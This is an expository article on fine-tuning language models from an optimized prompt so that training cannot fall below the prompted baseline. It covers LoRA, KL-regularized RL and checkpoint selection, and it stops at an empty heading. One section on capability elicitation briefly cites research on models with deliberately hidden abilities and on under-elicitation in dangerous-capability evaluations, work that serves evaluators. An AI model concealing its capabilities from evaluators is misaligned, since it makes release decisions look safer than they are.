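# Fine-tuning from the best known prompt so that it cannot do worse than prompting

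## What it means to fine-tune from the best prompt

Fine-tuning from the best prompt is a way of adapting a language model to a task. A developer first looks for the prompt, or input text, that gets the best results from the existing model, then trains the model further, starting from the behaviour that prompt produces. The aim is for the trained model to do at least as well as the original did with the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, and sometimes it does worse than prompting.

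A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and generates text by sampling from them. Its performance on a task depends on its prompt (the input text) and its weights (the billions of numbers set during training). One can try to improve that performance by searching for a better prompt or better weights.

Suppose a company wants a model to turn English questions into SQL, the query language most databases use. Given "Which customers in Lyon ordered twice last month?", the model writes a query. A checker runs the query and compares the rows it returns with the correct ones.

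### Searching over prompts, searching over weights

Prompt search changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed. In its simplest form, a person rewrites the instructions, for example by listing the tables, asking the model to work out which ones it needs before it writes anything, and mentioning that dates are stored as text. They can also add worked examples, such as a dozen questions with their correct queries, and the model will often pick up the pattern.

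Automatic optimizers use a language model to rewrite prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns from written feedback. It starts with a pool containing only the original prompt. In each round it draws a prompt from the pool, runs the system on a small batch of training tasks, and passes the transcripts, scores and any error messages to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and revises the instructions. A revision that does better on the batch joins the pool and gets a score on a separate validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on that set. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, the starting prompt for the second search was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt is a page long and includes advice to search for the wider region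 if the question is about that region but the first document covers a small parish.

The *elicitation prompt*, written p\*, is the best prompt that any such search has found so far. The *prompted baseline* is the original model's score with p\* in its input. A better prompt than p\* may always exist.

Weight search, or fine-tuning, changes the numbers inside the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with correct SQL queries and adjusts the weights to make those queries more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct queries. The model writes its own queries, the checker scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This training is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just produced. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it usually requires tens of thousands of attempts for a new task.

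Updating every weight of a large model costs a lot of memory, so many developers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. As *AILoRA* (2025) sets out, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training only adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $r$, the rank, is small. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and $r$ is 16, then $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model is exactly the original one before the first update.

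Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, write the two searches side by side, which makes it easy to see what each one holds fixed. Let $\mathcal{M}_\theta(p, x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$, given prompt $p$ and question $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer $y$. With one prompt shared by all questions, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the searches are:

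$$\text{prompt search:}\quad \min_{p} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_{\theta_0}(p, x_i), y_i)$$

$$\text{weight search:}\quad \min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_{\theta}(p, x_i), y_i)$$

$$\text{combined search:}\quad \min_{\theta,\, p} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_{\theta}(p, x_i), y_i)$$

The second line still contains $p$ because fine-tuning always happens under some prompt, even if it is hasty or empty, and the choice of prompt affects the result. When Bo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several documents, they varied only the training prompt. With poor prompts, the fine-tuned model did worse than prompt optimization had done without any training.

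### When training ends up below a prompt

How often this happens depends on the task. In the same work, all four fine-tuning methods beat all four prompt optimizers on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, three of the optimizers again trailed every fine-tuning method, but the fourth, OPRO, beat them all. The larger of the two models scored 51.6% with no optimization, 63.7% with the best fine-tuning method, and 75.1% with OPRO's prompt. On the smaller model, OPRO won by a narrower margin, 62.6% to 60.4%. A stronger commercial model wrote OPRO's prompts, though the model being tested still had to solve the problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts also beat a standard reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average across six tasks.

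Fine-tuning can even make a model worse than it was with a plain prompt before training. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers almost exactly the company's task. Of two Gemini 2.5 models fine-tuned on pairs of questions and SQL queries, one fell from 73.17% to 72.50% and the other rose from 73.00% to 73.83%. On the 40 most complex queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62.5% to 57.5%, a difference of two queries, which is far too few to support a conclusion. The paper's explanation is that the training pairs contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned to fill in templates instead of working through the structure of the database as it did before.

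None of these low scores shows that the model lacks the ability. On GSM8K, the original weights solved three quarters of the problems when given the right prompt, so the model had the ability before training, and the weight search failed to find settings that kept it. A high score proves that some combination of weights and prompt can do the task, but a low score is evidence against this only to the extent that the search was thorough.

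The gap must be larger than chance would produce, so two queries out of 40 is not enough. The prompt also must not effectively supply the capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that meets this second condition. By this standard, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

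### Why evaluators care

A disappointing training run is a nuisance for the company with the SQL task, which throws away the new weights and goes back to the prompt. But the same result can mislead people who test models for dangerous abilities, because they may report the fine-tuned score as an estimate of the most the model can do.

Evaluators call getting a model to show what it can do *capability elicitation*. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines it as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Evaluators tend to regard fine-tuning as the strongest technique. *The Elicitation Game*, which compared several techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, recommends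 fine-tuning as the method of choice wherever possible.

Decisions about releasing a model can depend on how well fine-tuning brings out its abilities. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It scored below OpenAI's o3, and that result contributed to the decision to release. A training run that missed part of the model's ability would make such a release look safer than it is. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, calls on signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and lists both fine-tuning and prompt engineering as means. It also requires them to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse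 the model. An attacker who finds p\* can reach the prompted baseline without any training, so an evaluator whose fine-tuned model scores lower has not matched that attacker.

Training can fall short for ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do worse by imitating human demonstrations than by following strategies that suit it. On one benchmark of research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to copy the humans would lose that habit. Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, cannot reward a strategy the model never tries. A good prompt can help with both problems by asking for the strategy outright.

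### Held-out data and KL divergence

Fine-tuning updates a model's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy is a *checkpoint*, and checkpoint 0 is the original model. Developers choose among checkpoints, or among prompts, using a *selection set* of examples that are kept out of training and used only for making the choice. They compute the final score on a *test set* that is used for neither training nor selection.

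The selection and final test sets have to stay separate because choosing the highest of many noisy scores overstates the winner's accuracy. Suppose twenty checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on a 100-question selection test. Chance typically moves each score by four or five points. If those errors are independent, the top checkpoint will score about 78% on average, but it would average 70% on a fresh test set. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, lists tuning on the reporting data among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with a handful more for first experiments.

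Scores show whether two models do equally well. *KL divergence* measures how differently they behave. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible outputs $y$, it is:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Imagine that for one question only two SQL queries have any real chance of coming out, a correct one and a wrong one. With p\* in its input the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A fine-tuned copy, working without the prompt, gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the copy from the prompted model is

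$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

The divergence would be zero if the two distributions were identical, and it is never negative. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.223, so the order matters. A second copy that has improved on the prompted model, with 0.95 on the correct query and 0.05 on the wrong one, also has a divergence above zero, about 0.14. A small KL divergence means that a model behaves like the prompted original, which is reassuring if the model might have got worse but also limits how much it can have improved.

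### Three ways to start from the prompt

The most direct way is to keep p\* in the training input. Every training example then starts with the elicitation prompt, as does every question given to the finished model. With a LoRA adapter whose output starts at zero, the model at checkpoint 0 is the prompted original, so training starts at the prompted baseline. In the GSM8K case, a run that started from the unoptimized model would have had to gain 23 points to match that baseline. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learners* (2025) takes this approach by fine-tuning directly on prompts that contain worked examples, and the whole prompt shapes the updates. The drawback is a longer input for every query for as long as the model is in use.

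*Context distillation* moves the prompt's effect into the weights, so the prompt no longer has to be in the input. The original model receives p\* and the question, a copy receives only the question, and the copy is trained to reduce the KL divergence between their output distributions. If this succeeds, the copy behaves as though the prompt were there, and further fine-tuning can start from it. The better the distillation works, the closer that starting point is to the prompted baseline.

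A developer can also keep the training method unchanged and compare the model with the prompted baseline on the selection set at each checkpoint. If training has done harm, the developer stops and returns to the best earlier version, which may be checkpoint 0 with p\* in its input. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly advises evaluators with several fine-tuned versions of a model to use the highest-performing one. Here, the prompted original is also a candidate. The comparison is fair only if both candidates run in the same *harness*, the code that builds the model's input, runs its tools and decides when it stops.

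The check works with either of the other two methods, and a cautious developer would probably use it with both.

### Three claims that sound like one

The claim that fine-tuning from the best prompt "cannot do worse than prompting" can mean several things. We write $S(\theta, p)$ for the true score of a model with weights $\theta$ and prompt $p$.

1. The best fine-tuned model that exists within reach of training is no worse than the prompted one: $\max_\theta S(\theta, p^*) \ge S(\theta_0, p^*)$.
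2. The model that training actually returns, with weights $\hat\theta$, is no worse than the prompted one: $S(\hat\theta, p^*) \ge S(\theta_0, p^*)$.
3. Combining the two searches beats the best result of prompt search alone and also the best result of weight search alone.

The claim about the best reachable model is about which models exist, and it holds even if every training run goes badly, because the unchanged weights are one of the options. The claim about the returned model is about what a procedure produces with a finite data set, a particular learning rate and a noisy selection test. An evaluator needs this second claim before putting a number in a report. The claim that the combination wins matters most to the company with the SQL task, which has to decide whether to pay for both searches.

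Each claim can hold while the next one fails. A training run can wreck a model even though harmless settings of the weights were available. A procedure that always returns the original model with p\* is never worse than prompting, but it never improves on it either. A combined search might beat the prompt by a wide margin yet only tie with ordinary fine-tuning, in which case the prompt search added nothing. The following sections test the claims in this order, beginning with the best reachable model.

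## The argument that the best fine-tuned model cannot be worse than the prompted one

A model's true score on a task is an average over the questions it might receive and the answers it might give. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, call this average $J$. They study agents whose weights and surrounding code change in turn, but the notation works equally well for a prompt. With weights $\theta$ and prompt $p$,

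$$J(\theta, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of questions, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$, and $R$ is the checker's mark, which is 1 for an SQL query that returns the right rows and 0 for any other. This is the score $S$ from the previous section, written out.

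Let $\Theta$ be the set of all weights that training could reach. The original weights $\theta_0$ belong to this set, because training can always leave the model as it was. The largest number in a list is at least as large as any particular entry, so

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta, p^*) \;\ge\; J(\theta_0, p^*)$$

This argument uses no facts about language models. It would hold even if $\Theta$ contained only $\theta_0$, in which case the two sides would be equal. It shows that the best reachable model is no worse than the prompted one, but does not show whether it is any better.

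The same reasoning applies to the prompt search. If the search keeps the default prompt $p_0$ among its candidates and measures scores accurately, then p\* is at least as good as $p_0$ on the original weights. This gives a chain:

$$\max_{\theta,\, p} J(\theta, p) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta, p^*) \;\ge\; J(\theta_0, p^*) \;\ge\; J(\theta_0, p_0)$$

The argument does not show that $\max_\theta J(\theta, p^*)$ is higher than $\max_\theta J(\theta, p_0)$, the best result of fine-tuning under the default prompt. The prompt $p^*$ is the best one found for the original weights, and another prompt might suit the trained weights better. So the argument shows that the best model fine-tuned under $p^*$ does at least as well as the original model prompted with $p^*$, but only an experiment can show whether $p^*$ is a good prompt to train under.

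A developer would ideally find the joint maximum at the left of the chain. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, take this as their goal for systems that call a model several times. They describe the problem as intractable because the space of prompts and weights is enormous and the intermediate calls come with neither gradients nor correct answers.

### Why a low-rank adapter starts at the prompted baseline

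Full fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ by definition. A LoRA adapter also starts there. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, sets $B$ to zero at the start, so the correction $BA$ is zero whatever random values $A$ holds. With $p^*$ in the input, the model with the untrained adapter therefore has a true score of exactly $J(\theta_0, p^*)$.

It might seem safer to set both matrices to zero, but then the model could never learn. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two small matrices are

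$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top G$$

If $A$ and $B$ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so training never changes either matrix. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) identifies this as a saddle point. If $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, the first update changes $B$, and then $A$ starts to change as well.

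The guaranteed minimum is the prompted baseline at any adapter rank, because $B = 0$ is always available. A rank-16 adapter can make every correction that a rank-4 adapter can, so a higher rank can raise the best reachable score but cannot lower it.

Some variants of LoRA start with a nonzero update to the weights. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested starting both matrices at nonzero values, which adds random noise to the original weights. Training worked better at small learning rates, and the noise generally didn't reduce the final accuracy. That looks like a good trade for most purposes, but it makes checkpoint 0 slightly different from the prompted model, so a developer relying on the argument above has to evaluate the prompted model separately.

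### Three conditions

The inequality holds only under three conditions, each easy to violate in practice: p\* stays in the input, $\theta_0$ stays among the candidates, and both models are scored on the same measure.

A developer who trains with the default prompt instead of p\* is maximizing $J(\theta, p_0)$, so the best weights are only guaranteed to score at least $J(\theta_0, p_0)$. Soylu and colleagues' method, BetterTogether, includes a step like this. It optimizes the prompt, runs the model with it, and keeps the transcripts that end in a correct answer. It then replaces the optimized prompt with a plain one before fine-tuning on those transcripts. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B classified iris flowers by species. It scored 48.0% with the plain prompt, 79.3% after prompt optimization, and 44.0% after the fine-tuning step that followed. The test set had only 50 flowers, but a drop of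 35 points is too large to attribute to chance. The argument does not guarantee a score of at least 79.3% here, because the fine-tuning step was not searching for weights that do well with the optimized prompt. Context distillation addresses the separate question of whether fine-tuning can reproduce a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed.

A developer who picks the best of checkpoints 1 to 20 has left the original weights, checkpoint 0, out of the comparison. Bo and colleagues fine-tune their model once as a warm-up before searching jointly over prompts and weights, so the search starts from weights that have already changed. Including the original weights takes one more evaluation. It takes no extra storage with LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen and trains a separate adapter.

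The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems and testing it on 500 others. The measures included pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled answers is right. With more training epochs, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@N kept falling for $N$ of 256 or more. The more probability a model puts on its most likely answer, the less it gains from extra attempts. The company with the SQL task cares about pass@1 because it shows its users one query. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts and check them all needs to compare the models at a large $N$, where a model that beats the prompted baseline on pass@1 may do worse.

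### The reinforcement-learning version

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reference is the original model with p\* in its input, the optimum has an exact formula, which shows how much there is to gain.

Fix one question $x$ and write $a(y) = \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, p^*)$ for the prompted model's probability of answering $y$. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. The goal is to choose a distribution $q$ over answers that maximizes

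$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, a)$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the prompted model. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the solution from little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The candidate solution is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

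It multiplies the prompted model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. To see that nothing does better, write out the divergence of any other distribution $q$ from $q^*$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)\, Z}{a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \ln Z$$

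Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, a) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on $q$, and it lowers the total unless $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the unique maximizer.

Now compare it with the prompted model. Setting $q = a$ makes the penalty vanish and leaves an objective of $\mathbb{E}_a[r]$. Since $q^*$ does at least as well,

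$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_a[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_a[r]$$

The best fine-tuned policy's expected reward cannot be lower than the prompted model's, and if the policy has moved at all, its reward must have risen by at least $\beta$ times the distance. This follows from the earlier argument, with $a$ as the candidate that was always available. The argument still works if no setting of the weights can produce $q^*$ exactly, because $a$ is among the policies training can reach, so the best of them must score at least as well on the objective.

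Suppose the prompted model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$. Then

$$q^*(\text{correct}) = \frac{0.6 \times e^{1}}{0.6 \times e^{1} + 0.4 \times e^{0}} = \frac{1.631}{2.031} \approx 0.80$$

The success rate rises from 60% to about 80%. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.095, so the gain of 0.20 is well above the required minimum. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would give a success rate of 92%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce.

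With this kind of reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ whatever the starting odds, so a better prompt leads to a better optimum. If the default prompt had given 40% on this question, starting from it with the same $\beta$ would have led to 64% instead of 80%. A question with a success rate of zero stays at zero for every $\beta$.

For this reason, we can't tell how much a model could gain from an average of 60% alone. The optimum at $\beta = 1$ is 80% if the model solves every question 60% of the time, but only 60% if it always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. A prompt that gets the model to solve one of those unsolved questions once in a hundred attempts barely raises the prompted baseline, but it produces correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward.

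In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proves a similar result for GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Any success rate at which repeated GRPO updates can settle is higher than the reference model's, as long as the reference model solves the question sometimes but not always. The proof treats each update as an exact maximization over all possible policies and leaves out the clipping that GRPO normally uses to limit step size.

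### Where the argument stops

The scores below are invented to illustrate what the company with the SQL task might find if it fine-tuned its model once under the default prompt and once under p\*.

| Weights | Default prompt | p\* | A third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 62 | not tried |
| Tuned under the default prompt | 57 | not tried | not tried |
| Tuned under p\* | 48 | 66 | 70, but nobody tried it |

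Fine-tuning under the default prompt raised the score by 17 points to 57, but the company's existing system already scored 62. This is consistent with the argument, because the floor for that run was the default prompt's original score of 40.

Fine-tuning under p\* reached 66, but it could have reached 55. The inequality means that some reachable weights score at least 62 with p\*, and a run with too high a learning rate can overshoot them. In reinforcement learning, nobody computes the optimum by listing every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that PPO, another common method, only approximates the optimum by sampling answers, scoring them and updating the weights.

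Mroueh bounds how much this approximation can lower the success rate. If the errors from all the updates, measured as the distance between the real and ideal policies, add up to $\delta$, then the final success rate is within $2\delta$ of the ideal one. With an ideal rate of 80% and a prompted baseline of 60%, the bound guarantees that the trained model beats the baseline only if $\delta$ is below 0.1. A developer can't check that directly, because it would require knowing the ideal policy.

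Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school-level maths problems, with $\beta = 0.1$. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate hardly changed on questions that it never solved at the start, as the theory predicts. For a question that it solved even 1% of the time at the start, the formula gives a final rate above 99%. Training moved the success rates towards the predicted values and then stalled, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

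#### Training loss and task score

Every number in the grid is a score, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't maximize the score. It minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the demonstrations. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, write out what this amounts to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{constant}$$

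Here $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The nested-search argument applies to this loss too, so the best reachable loss is no higher than the original model's. But a lower loss only means that the model imitates the demonstrations more closely. If the people who wrote the company's example queries get half of them wrong, a perfect imitator also gets half wrong. A model that starts with a score of 62 with p\* could fall towards 50 while its loss decreases at every step.

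Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy even when the demonstrations are correct. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions that come with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.09%. When they trained it on its own correct solutions, accuracy rose to 94.62%. They attribute this to a model's own outputs disturbing its reasoning and style of response less.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a similar pattern from pilot runs meant to make a model think less before answering. Training on the model's own current outputs left its accuracy unchanged at 49%, while four recipes that used text from other sources lowered it by 5 to 14 points, however good the text was. Outputs from one training stage earlier counted as text from another source. These results favour on-policy training, at least when the model is already fairly good at the task.

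Weak demonstrations don't always do harm, though. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the written reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Before training, the student scored 60.2% on MATH and 40.0% on AMC, another set of competition problems, while the teacher scored 59.0% and 27.5%. After training, the student did far better than either had before. It seems to have learned how the teacher sets out a problem without learning all of its mistakes.

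The loss does not reliably predict which of these will happen. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked loss and accuracy on problems unlike the training ones, and both rose between checkpoints 50 and 140. A developer who had stopped at the lowest loss would have missed more accurate models.

#### Other prompts and other questions

The model that scores 66 with p\* scores only 48 with the default prompt. That is better than the original model's 40 but worse than the 57 from ordinary fine-tuning, so a user who leaves out p\* would be better off with the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

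Real models can be this sensitive to a prompt's wording. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), agents were trained with a single wording, and changing it reduced their success rate by up to 30% in some scenarios. Training with several wordings made agents more consistent.

*PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fragility in fine-tuned models generally, and addresses it by drawing prompts at random from a prepared set during training. The search then maximizes the average score over those prompts, which guarantees only that this average will be no lower than the original model's. The original model's average is lower than its score with p\* unless all the prompts are as good as p\*, so a developer who trains this way should still compare the result with the prompted baseline.

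The 70 in the last column is a problem for anyone who wants to know the model's best possible score. The prompt search chose p\* for the original weights, and training changed how the model responds to instructions. Nobody repeated the search after training, so the company gets only 66. An evaluator would also report 66, but an attacker who happened on the third prompt would get 70, so the inequality gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound.

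All these scores are also averages over one distribution of questions. Suppose the training questions concern a shop's orders, and users then start asking about a hospital's appointments. The model that gained four points on orders might have lost ten on appointments. The argument doesn't rule this out, because $J$ for the hospital is a different function. Similarly, a model that has memorized its training answers can do better on the training questions but worse on new ones from the same shop.

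### Alternating between prompt and weights

The untried 70 suggests an obvious next step, which is to search for a prompt again after training, then train again under the new prompt, and so on. If the developer accepts each change only when it doesn't lower the score, then

$$J(\theta_0, p_0) \le J(\theta_0, p_1) \le J(\theta_1, p_1) \le J(\theta_1, p_2) \le \dots$$

The score never falls, and since it can't exceed 100% it must eventually level off.

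The argument depends on the rule for accepting changes. Soylu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K for two consecutive rounds without such a rule. Its score rose from 72.7% to 75.1% after the first round, then fell to 44.1% after the second. A developer who compared the two models would have kept the one from the first round. In practice, the comparison uses estimated scores, so a worse model can be accepted because it scored well by chance. The next section discusses this problem.

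A score that never falls can still get stuck. Suppose the company has another prompt, $p'$, which tells the model to run a trial query, look at the rows that come back, and then write the final one. The original model handles this badly. There are also weights $\theta'$ that would handle it very well, but they make the model worse at writing a query in one go, which is what p\* asks for. These scores are invented too:

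| Weights | p\* | $p'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 55 |
| $\theta'$ | 58 | 75 |

From the original weights and p\*, changing only the prompt lowers the score by seven points, and changing only the weights lowers it by four. If these are the only options, the developer rejects both and stays at 62, although making both changes together would give 75. The pair $(\theta_0, p^*)$ is a *local optimum*, meaning that no change to one part improves the score while the other part stays fixed.

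Kim and colleagues found something similar when they alternated between training a model and rewriting its harness, which includes the prompt. On competition maths problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model, harness search alone reached only 0.42%, while training alone reached 15.42%. The original model hit its limit on response length in about 96% of attempts, and none of the new harnesses fixed that. After a little training, harness search needed only 4,608 attempts to raise the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.83% to 4.38%. With the original weights, ten times as many attempts had added just 0.63 percentage points.

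The length of each phase also mattered. One long round of training followed by one long harness search reached 15.63%, while shorter alternating phases reached 24.79%. Kim and colleagues argue that a long phase fits one component too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. Phases can also be too short. In one run with very brief harness searches, the search accepted a candidate that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and training became unstable.

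Shorter phases would not get the SQL company from 62 to 75, however, because every path that changes one part at a time starts by lowering the score. The company would have to accept a lower score for a while, or train under $p'$ even though $p'$ is the worse prompt for its current model.

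## Stopping training by comparison with the prompted model

Some reachable model is at least as good as the prompted original, but a training run may not find it, so a careful developer tests each checkpoint against the original. For the company with the SQL task, the steps might be:

1. Before training, set aside a selection set of 500 questions. Fix the harness, the scoring rule and the number of checkpoints to save, say twenty.
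2. Run the original model with p\* on all 500 questions and record which ones it gets right. This is checkpoint 0.
3. Train the model. Run each new checkpoint on the same 500 questions, with the prompt it will have in use, and record the results in the same way.
4. Stop after the twentieth checkpoint, or earlier if several in a row score below checkpoint 0.
5. Return the checkpoint with the highest score. If none beats checkpoint 0, return the original model with p\*.

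However badly training goes, the returned model can't score below the prompted baseline on the selection set, because checkpoint 0 is one of the candidates. On new questions this holds only approximately, since a checkpoint can score highest on the selection set by luck.

The guarantee comes from the last step. Stopping early only saves compute, and stopping too readily can end a good run. By the calculation below, a checkpoint that is truly one point better than the prompted model will score below it about a quarter of the time, so the fourth step requires several low scores before training stops. Kim and colleagues use a similar patience rule in their alternating search, though they choose the best point on test data.

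The scoring rule has to count every kind of failure. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a check of this kind, done before a small fine-tuned model replaces a large prompted one. The smaller of two candidates, with 4 billion parameters, made decent decisions, but 12% of its outputs were malformed, which ruled it out.

### What 500 questions can show

The company has 21 candidates, counting checkpoint 0. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write out the standard bound on how far $k$ measured scores $\hat S_t$ can stray from the true scores $S_t$ on $n$ questions:

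$$\Pr\{\text{some } |\hat S_t - S_t| > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; 2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a single average, and the factor $k$ comes from adding up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. Setting the right side to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 21 / 0.05)}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.082$$

With 95% confidence, every score is within 8.2 points of its true value. The returned model could still be up to about 16 points worse than the prompted model (checkpoint 0), if its own score was 8.2 points too high and checkpoint 0's was 8.2 points too low.

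The bound assumes that the questions are independent draws from the distribution users will draw from, and that each mark lies between 0 and 1. The candidates may depend on each other, but not on the selection questions. A single run with fixed settings meets this last condition even if the developer stops it early, because the scores affect only when training stops, not what each checkpoint contains. If the developer looks at the scores, lowers the learning rate and trains again, the new checkpoints depend on the selection questions and the bound no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists this kind of tuning and checking a stopping condition among the common ways of reusing held-out data adaptively.

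Sixteen points is very pessimistic, because the bound ignores the fact that all the candidates answer the same questions. Questions that two models both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. If the models disagree on a share $q$ of questions and their true scores differ by $\Delta$, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

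With 10% disagreement and two nearly equal models, this comes to 1.4 points. Testing the two models on separate sets of 500 questions would give about 3 points.

Suppose checkpoint 12 answers 32 questions correctly that the prompted model got wrong, but misses 18 that the prompted model got right. It scores 64.8% against the prompted model's 62.0%, a gain of two standard errors. If the company had tested only this checkpoint, a gain that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

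But checkpoint 12 was the best of twenty. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So if all twenty checkpoints were exactly as good as the prompted model, and their gains were independent, the best would show an apparent gain of about 1.87 × 1.4 = 2.6 points, which means the observed 2.8 is hardly evidence of a real improvement. If all twenty were 1.5 points worse than the prompted model, the best would still look about 1.1 points better, and the company would usually replace a good system with a worse one.

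*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the same bias in model leaderboards, points out that keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't remove it, because it comes from sampling noise.

### Why real checkpoints are correlated

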